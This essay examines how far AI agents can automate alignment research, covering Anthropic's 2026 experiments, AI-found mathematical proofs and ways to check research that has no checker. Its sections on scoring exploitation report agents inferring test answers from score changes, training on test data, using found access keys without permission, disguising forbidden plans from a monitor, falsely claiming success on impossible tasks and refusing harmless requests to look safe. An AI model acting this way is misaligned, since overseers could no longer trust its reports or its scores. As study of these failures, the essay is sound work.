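In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) makes a similar separation using economists' analysis of delegation, in which a "principal" asks an "agent" to act on their behalf. LaCroix describes three ways for an AI system to be misaligned. Its formal objective may not capture what the principal wants, people may be unable to observe or verify what it does, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems need not fix the others. For example, a completely transparent system could do exactly what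 its developer wanted and still harm people the developer never consulted.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also separates the two difficulties, listing "plural and contested values" and the limits of human expertise in verification as two of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Both affect the judgements people use to train AI systems, but experts who could verify every factual claim in a model's answer might still disagree about whether the answer was good.

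Researchers need better evidence when a question has an answer they can't observe directly. They can build models with known flaws, develop tools for looking inside them, and compare methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. AI agents can help with all of this. If people disagree about what the answer should be, they need a fair way to decide, in which those affected can take part and later challenge the decision. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing governance as well as engineering. AI agents could still help with these disputes, for instance by surveying what people want or working out what each option would do.

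Some questions involve both difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming broadly, while a narrower definition covers only models that behave well in training to gain power later, so a model could be a schemer under one definition and not the other. Researchers can deal with this by saying which definition they mean. "Deception" is harder to define. Whether the medical chatbot that leaves out a frightening statistic is deceptive depends partly on how much the patient is entitled to know, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about that.

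If a developer treats a dispute about values as a technical problem, its agents will need a score to optimise, and whoever writes the score will have settled the dispute for everyone else. A developer that treats a hidden fact as a matter for agreement may trust a consensus that is wrong. If it surveyed its staff about whether the next model is scheming and all of them said no, the result would be good evidence only if the staff were good at detecting scheming, and their agreement would not show that they were.

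## What automated researchers have done where success can be scored

In two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026, teams of Claude agents scored higher on alignment problems than human researchers. The agents worked for days with little direction. But people chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents sometimes raised their scores without making the progress the scores were meant to measure.

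### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If the strong model simply copies the labels, it will repeat the weak model's mistakes. Researchers hope that even imperfect labels can bring out abilities the strong model already has.

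The teacher was a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the student's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher with the accuracy it would reach if it learned from correct labels. Their score, "performance gap recovered" or PGR, is

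PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model)

where each term is an accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, for a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

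Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, far fewer than the agents did. The people were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new methods and build on the researchers' code. The result is good evidence that a large, cheap search can do much better than a week of expert tuning, but weaker evidence about how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a researcher's.

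The agents did best with limited guidance. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that they reached only about three times the human score. In smaller trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that organised their own work. The self-organised agents often ran a quick test of an idea before spending hours on a full training run.

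One of the simpler resulting methods trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on the rest, and scored 0.68. A more elaborate method scored 0.78. It estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, partly by checking whether the strong model agreed, and used those estimates to correct the labels.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and coding problems were correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before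 training, which were much less accurate for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not directly test the method that scored 0.97.

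Wen and colleagues suspect they were partly to blame. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences of its own between replies, and they tried only one simple way of extracting those preferences, so other ways might work. But they also concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, and that a method will transfer only if the new setting shares those features.

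Part of this difficulty is unrelated to automation. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied weak-to-strong training for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, by training them on one set of preferences and testing them on another. It separated the loss of accuracy that would remain with correct training labels from the loss caused by using a weak teacher. The weak teacher accounted for 0.23 points with a method called ANCHOR and between 1.05 and 2.83 points with three other methods. Much of ANCHOR's remaining loss would have occurred even with perfect labels. A method can therefore come close to solving the problem that PGR measures and still produce a model that does badly on unfamiliar data.

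### How the agents exploited the scoring

Wen and colleagues tried to make their tasks hard to cheat on. They removed the correct labels from the agents' computing environments, so agents had to send their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. They also removed obvious clues from the data, for example by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not guess whether a program was correct from how hard the problem was.

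The agents found other ways to raise their scores. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that had probably written them. Some agents repeated the same training with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others used small changes in the returned score to infer the correct answers to individual test questions.

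The researchers had not predicted any of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

These shortcuts also worked on the harder or unfamiliar problems that the researchers had set aside to catch them, so this standard check did not reveal them either. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was more resistant to cheating, and Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught. But agents could submit to the chat test as often as they liked, so the final 0.97 partly reflects tuning to that test. The best method's success on maths and code is more convincing, since the agents had not developed it on those tasks.

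Some of this behaviour would be sensible in other circumstances, since running a program is a good way to find out whether it works. It defeated the purpose of the experiment only because the weak teacher represented people who would have no such easy way to check. The score did not reflect that purpose, so a person had to recognise that the agents had answered the wrong question.

### Scoring ten alignment failures

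Chen and colleagues moved from one problem to ten, each a familiar way for a model to misbehave:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
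- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They had up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

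closed fraction = (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the three fractions together and taking the cube root. The invented example below compares two methods.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Score with method A | Closed by A | Score with method B | Closed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
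| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary average | | | 0.57 | | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | | | 0.4 | | 0.5 |

The geometric mean ranks method B, which helps on all three benchmarks, above method A, which barely helps on the third. An ordinary average would rank method A higher. If method A had only matched the baseline on the third benchmark, its overall score would have been zero.

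A method that improves only one benchmark may have taught the model little more than how to pass that benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested this by having one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also did well on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

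### Safeguards and results

The August experiment closed several loopholes that agents had used in April. An agent submitted a trained model rather than a list of predictions, and a separate evaluator returned only summary scores. The operating system's file permissions kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden. Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not revise after seeing the results. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

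The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their final scores ranged from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with deception at 82%. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their benefit when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that scores a model's conversations from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The selected methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. This is their cleanest test because, unlike the hidden benchmark, it did not help them select the methods. But Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and judged the audits, so the test is not wholly independent, and a shared blind spot could affect every stage.

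Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in these audits. The researchers audited four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, from near the bottom of the rankings to the top. The deception score fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.4 for a method near the middle of the ranking, and was 5.7 for the winner. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.5 for a method near the middle and 2.1 for the winner. Methods near the middle of the ranking therefore achieved most of the improvement. With so few methods, the researchers could not tell whether improvement stopped beyond that point or only slowed, but the results are a reason to doubt that the last, hardest gains on a benchmark improve behaviour as much as the first.

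Most of the methods were not very original either. The agents had access to a survey of published research, compiled by four other agents, and tended to refine whatever approach was already popular. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from earlier work. When the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising, the agents found a method for power seeking that did much better in audits, but their new method for sycophancy did worse.

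### How the agents compared with human researchers

The researchers recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method outscored the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The researchers paid the recruits $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the graphics processors.

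The people were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and improve their ideas. If an agent's method damaged the model's general abilities, the agent could see the result and propose something gentler, while a person whose idea did the same damage scored zero. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

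Anthropic reports that on deception, the best methods from several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it includes only the best method from each run but all six human ideas. The best agent method scored only about 20% higher than the best human one. The two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly.

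Choosing the best of many scores introduces a further bias, because each score contains some random error and the highest of about 150 probably benefited from it. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and the random error had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would typically appear to close around 60%. The headline scores are therefore somewhat too high, but the agents' methods also did well in later tests, which suggests that the improvements were real.

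When the April results appeared, the newsletter Import AI (2026) suggested that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people still had. Chen and colleagues tested whether people were needed for that role by comparing 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. They found no clear difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 methods the agents were exploring no more widely than usual.

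This seems to conflict with the April finding that different starting points helped a great deal. A possible explanation is that the August agents all read the survey of existing research before starting, so those without a human starting idea still had plenty of human ideas to draw on. The researchers say the comparison tests who should choose the direction, not whether human ideas are useful.

### What the checks let through

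A model can look safer because it has become worse at everything, or because it refuses to answer. Chen and colleagues therefore measured general knowledge, maths and instruction-following before and after training. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on any of these fell entirely below the interval from before training.

These ranges were wide because there were only 200 instruction-following questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before failing. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. Any single drop could have been chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score of all, also lost 10 points on maths. The check was good at catching a collapse in a model's abilities, but it could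 not show that they were intact. The version of the paper titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) says that the methods "largely" preserved capability, which is a fairer description.

Excessive refusal was a bigger problem in a separate test, where twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 on a combined safety score, while the best acceptable one reached 22. The higher-scoring submission did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed the checks, 69 failed at least partly for this reason.

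The researchers caught these submissions because they already knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and had added a check for that. They had no comparable check for abilities they did not think to measure.

A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for attempted cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

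The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, though the eight attempts to mislead the reviewer suggest that some were trying a little.

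### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the experiments so far, strong agents repaired much weaker models, but the plan for automating alignment one generation at a time needs weaker models to repair stronger ones. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability.

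The unfinished model had received some initial training that included alignment examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training method. It tried to improve the model's results in Petri audits covering all ten failures. The researchers rejected any attempt that made the model significantly worse on any one failure, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or more aware that it was being tested.

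In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Coming that close with so little data is impressive. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a good score on this audit, and 65% was the highest score from many attempts. The released model's training had to prepare it for a much wider range of situations. Anthropic points out that the study left out some failures that matter in real products, such as political bias, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

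Even a perfect score would not show that the model had no hidden objectives, since a scheming model could behave well in every audit.

### Replications and related studies

Anthropic released the code for both experiments, but no independent team appears to have published a replication of either. The closest outside evidence is on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a raw model's score on a chosen benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers released.

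Newer agents have done better. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% when training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent beat the official version on using software tools correctly, 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% against 49.2% on a test of open-ended conversation. On a health benchmark that is also open-ended, it came within about two points of the official version. However, the agents in this test know which benchmark they are preparing a model for, while a developer has to produce one model that is reasonably good at all of them.

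Agents exploited the scoring here too. *PostTrainBench* found that some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. This kind of exploitation is evidently not limited to Anthropic's experiments.

Researchers agree less about how much direction agents need. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved on *PostTrainBench* results by adding structure to the agents' work, such as explicit stages for planning, data preparation and evaluation, but Wen and colleagues had found that a fixed workflow made their agents worse. The kind of structure may explain the difference, since a tool can help an agent keep good records without forcing it to do everything in the same order.

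*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied benchmark creation, a task closer to what people did in the Anthropic experiments. It found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also tested whether agents could find where cheating had inflated a piece of research's score, and they did poorly. Agents that are good at raising scores may therefore not yet be ready to design benchmarks or detect cheating on them.

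### The structure that people had supplied

The two Anthropic experiments show how much work it can take to prepare a problem for a solver. Simon thought this step gives most problems their structure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They paired a failure with a model only if the model's starting scores left room for improvement but were not so low that the model might lack the ability being tested. They also required each benchmark to have enough questions to distinguish a real improvement from noise.

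Wen and colleagues likewise chose two models with a large gap in performance, both small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The agents started with a definite test for any proposed solution and a feasible amount of computation for finding one, which are two of Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem.

The agents' achievement is still not trivial. The two researchers who reached 0.23 had the same data and the same score to aim for, but they left most of the gap for the agents to close. The April experiment therefore supports Simon's view that preparation is not the only real work.

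The need for quick feedback limits how far the results extend. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model has been working for days. At half an hour of training per method, one agent could try at most 96 methods in 48 hours, but only one if it took two days to find out whether a method had worked. They expect progress on such failures to be slower than progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, and suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

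The cheating shows that even these carefully prepared problems were less well structured than they looked. One of Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem is that its representation covers every move a solver might consider, including illegal ones. Wen and colleagues had not imagined that an agent would deduce test answers from changes in its score, so they had no rule against it until an agent did it. Each new rule added a little structure, but only after someone had looked at a high score and decided that the agent had got it by cheating.

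## What happens when a research result has no checker

The agents in Anthropic's experiments had a score to aim for, but people had built it and had to keep repairing it. Mathematicians have a more reliable test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Mathematics therefore helps to separate not knowing where to look for a solution from not being able to tell whether a proposed solution is right. The word "ill-structured" covers both difficulties. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overcame the first difficulty on some famous problems. Mathematicians also began to face a version of the second, as AI-written papers arrived faster than people could absorb them.

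### A vast search with a definite test

Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how much the number of primes below any given size can differ from its predicted value. For 167 years, nobody knew which ideas a proof would need.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. There was no paper to read. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge posted a four-page note and the source code for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code ran to 17 million lines, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification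 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the statement in Mathlib with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
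4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which assumes only standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This matters because a sceptic could doubt the checkers themselves, especially since Lean had recently had a bug in its core. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes to accept the full proof.

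Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. A similar overlap was a weakness in Anthropic's alignment experiments, but it mattered much less here because other people reached the same result with other programs.

People could accept the result without trusting Claude or following its reasoning. In Carlsmith's terms, the evaluation was entirely output-focused. The communities ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected. The certificate would therefore have been just as reliable if a scheming AI system had supplied the proof.

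This strongly supports Simon's view that machines can search for a solution without knowing in advance what the search will involve. It also removes one argument against automating alignment research, since an open-ended search does not by itself make a problem unsuitable for AI.

### Choosing what the computer should check

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement means what it should. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If a programmer forgot to require that the numbers be positive, the resulting statement would be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

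Lean would accept this as meaningful, but nobody could prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case mathematicians settled centuries ago. A proof of that case would pass every check of its logic but leave most of the theorem unproved.

People can catch such mistakes easily when the statement is short. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) saw little room for trickery in that statement.

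Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding what the proof establishes requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem using them.

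Anyone who wanted to prove that an AI system was not scheming would face a harder version of this problem. Mathematicians agree on what the finite simple groups are, so an expert with enough time could compare Axiom's definitions with the published ones. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of scheming to compare with. A definition that was too narrow would make the theorem easier to prove, and the checker would still accept the proof.

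### OpenAI's 722 papers

The proof about the zeta function was one of 722 papers that OpenAI posted on 6 October, all written by an internal model. The papers described solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a reported solution or progress. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 45% of the papers included some Lean code.

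OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. If they had come with complete formal proofs, a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

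Fourteen other papers needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, which is less than 1%. But this counts only the serious errors found within a day, so the true number could be higher.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when papers build on one another. Another paper in the release, on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If, for illustration, each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. An overall safety assessment that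 relied on a chain of AI-written papers would accumulate risk in the same way.

Even a paper with Lean code may have an unchecked main result. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume that a computer had checked more than it had.

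A release like this could help estimate how many errors expert reviewers miss, which is hard to study in alignment research. Mathematicians could read the papers that lack formal proofs and record which ones they believe. Later attempts to formalise those papers would reveal mistakes the readers missed. Alignment researchers have no similar way to find errors they did not plant themselves.

### A correct answer without understanding

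In September 2026, before these releases, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, they called problem solving only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

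Their argument is partly historical. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people could not solve one without it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas in them, and that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics.

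A measure can stop working even though it has not changed. For example, alignment tests became weaker evidence once models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise them.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed part of it in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept some proofs that are too long for any one person to absorb fully. A community could learn to interpret AI-written proofs together, as it does with human-written ones.

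The Riemann proof gives Nguyen's argument some support, since mathematicians can take as long as they need to work out the proof's ideas now that a computer has established that it is correct. People reviewing an overall safety assessment could not put off understanding as easily. With no program to certify the conclusion, they would have to understand the argument to judge whether it was right. A loss of understanding would therefore deprive alignment researchers of one of their main ways to find errors, as well as the insight that mathematicians would lose.

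### Asking authors to explain their papers

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have made authors' understanding part of the review process. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. For the 2027 conference, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how.

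Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC's organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and its public list shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, though outside reviewers share the work. Limiting each author to five papers may have kept the number of submissions from rising further, but it still roughly doubled.

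The video is a sensible way to find authors who cannot explain their own work. It is a weaker test of whether the work is correct, because people can understand an argument and still overlook a flaw in it. It would also become less useful as AI systems took over alignment research. In the late stage of the plan, there might be no one who understands a safety assessment well enough to present it. An AI system could present it instead, but it might explain a mistaken argument as fluently as a sound one.

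### How often models misreport their work

In 2025, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi tested whether language models could prove easy conjectures. Bowkis and colleagues cite this test as an example of compelling but false proofs. Just over a year after the test, AI systems were proving famous conjectures. They still made mistakes, as the sign error showed, but mathematicians could use Lean to screen out false proofs, however convincing they looked.

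When a result has no checker, researchers need another way to know that a model's report is false. One way is to give the model an impossible task, so that any claim of success must be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues quote two such results from company reports in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

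These figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they can't be used to judge which model was more honest. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The tests are deliberately extreme, and the rates on ordinary work are probably lower, since a model is less likely to fake a result when it can finish the task.

The effect on a research programme depends on how much of the work the agents cannot do. Suppose an agent completes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. If 20 of its 100 tasks are impossible, it will report about 86 successes, of which about 6 (7%) are false. If 60 are impossible, it will report about 57 successes, of which about 17 (30%) are false. Someone who reads only the reports cannot tell which situation they are in, even if they know the 29% figure.

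Alignment researchers often do not know whether existing methods can answer a question. They could adapt the impossible-task method by giving an agent data that cannot support a conclusion, such as the results of an honesty experiment with the comparison group removed. If the agent still reported a finding, the researchers would know it had overstated the evidence, even if they did not know whether the finding was true. This would work only for gaps in the evidence that the researchers could recognise.

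### Testing judgement about research

An AI system's success on existing mathematical problems is weak evidence that it can choose a good problem. Claude did not formulate the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that were already open.

The October result on the zeta function is somewhat better evidence of conceptual ability. The paper modestly describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The model had found a valuable connection that people had missed. The goal was already clear, though, so the model did not have to decide which question was worth asking.

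Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research would probably be good overall, although it could contribute to dangerous technologies. Researchers could try to learn more from the conceptual work people have already done. Cotton-Barratt also proposes creating benchmarks for conceptual research, or at least identifying good ideas for them. But a benchmark needs scores that people can trust, and these are hard to get in conceptual research.

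One way around this is to use finished research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest collecting the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project, giving an agent the records up to some point, and comparing how well the agent and human researchers continue the work from there. The project should be more recent than the agent's training data, so that the agent cannot remember the outcome.

Anthropic did a similar internal comparison of Claude's suggestions with what its researchers had done next, but a Claude model judged the suggestions without anyone trying them. A stronger test would be to carry out both options and compare the results. This would be practical when choosing between two experiments that each take an afternoon, but much harder when choosing between research programmes, whose value may become clear only after several years.

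Predictions about experiments are easier to check, because the experiment shows whether they were right. An AI system might outperform human researchers at this without being especially accurate, since Wen and colleagues were often wrong about which of their agents' ideas would succeed.

Good research judgement takes more than accurate prediction. An AI system might correctly predict that a new training method would halve a model's score on a deception test without knowing whether the model would become more honest or just better at recognising the test. Both explanations predict the same score, so to tell them apart, someone would have to think of an experiment in which they predict different results.

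Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can predict groups of related events, which is closer to what an overall safety assessment requires. For example, an agent might estimate the chance that three models from the same developer will all fail a safety test. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If they all fail for the same reason, it could be as high as 10%. Researchers can check such predictions on current models, although the links between failures may differ in more capable models.

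### Where the comparison with mathematics fails

Alignment research can lack a perfect checker and still have useful tests, such as trying a method on a model with a known flaw. These tests are less conclusive than a formal proof, but they are much better than asking whether a paper sounds convincing. Comparing alignment research with mathematics therefore makes it look harder to check than it is.

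The comparison is too favourable in other respects. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will remain valid, but evidence about one AI model may not apply to its successor. Mistakes may also be harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw three papers in a day, and the worst result was probably some wasted time, but a developer might be unable to withdraw a dangerous system.

The most important difference is that even after a theorem about alignment was certified, someone would still have to show that its definitions fit real AI systems. The Lean community, by contrast, certified exactly the statement that mathematicians had wanted to prove since 1859. If AI agents could prove alignment theorems in large numbers, people would have more reliable mathematics to work with, but they would also have to judge the relevance of many more theorems.

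## Whether hard judgements can be trained or broken into checkable parts

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for tasks that reviewers tend to misjudge. One is generalisation, in which developers train agents on checkable tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. The other is scalable oversight, in which developers try to improve the judgements themselves, usually by splitting a hard question into easier parts.

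### Will skills carry over?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects broad training to produce broad skills. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared this to what happened with early language models. The first ones learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet, and models then began to do things nobody had trained them to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could follow the pattern to roughly estimate the next price.

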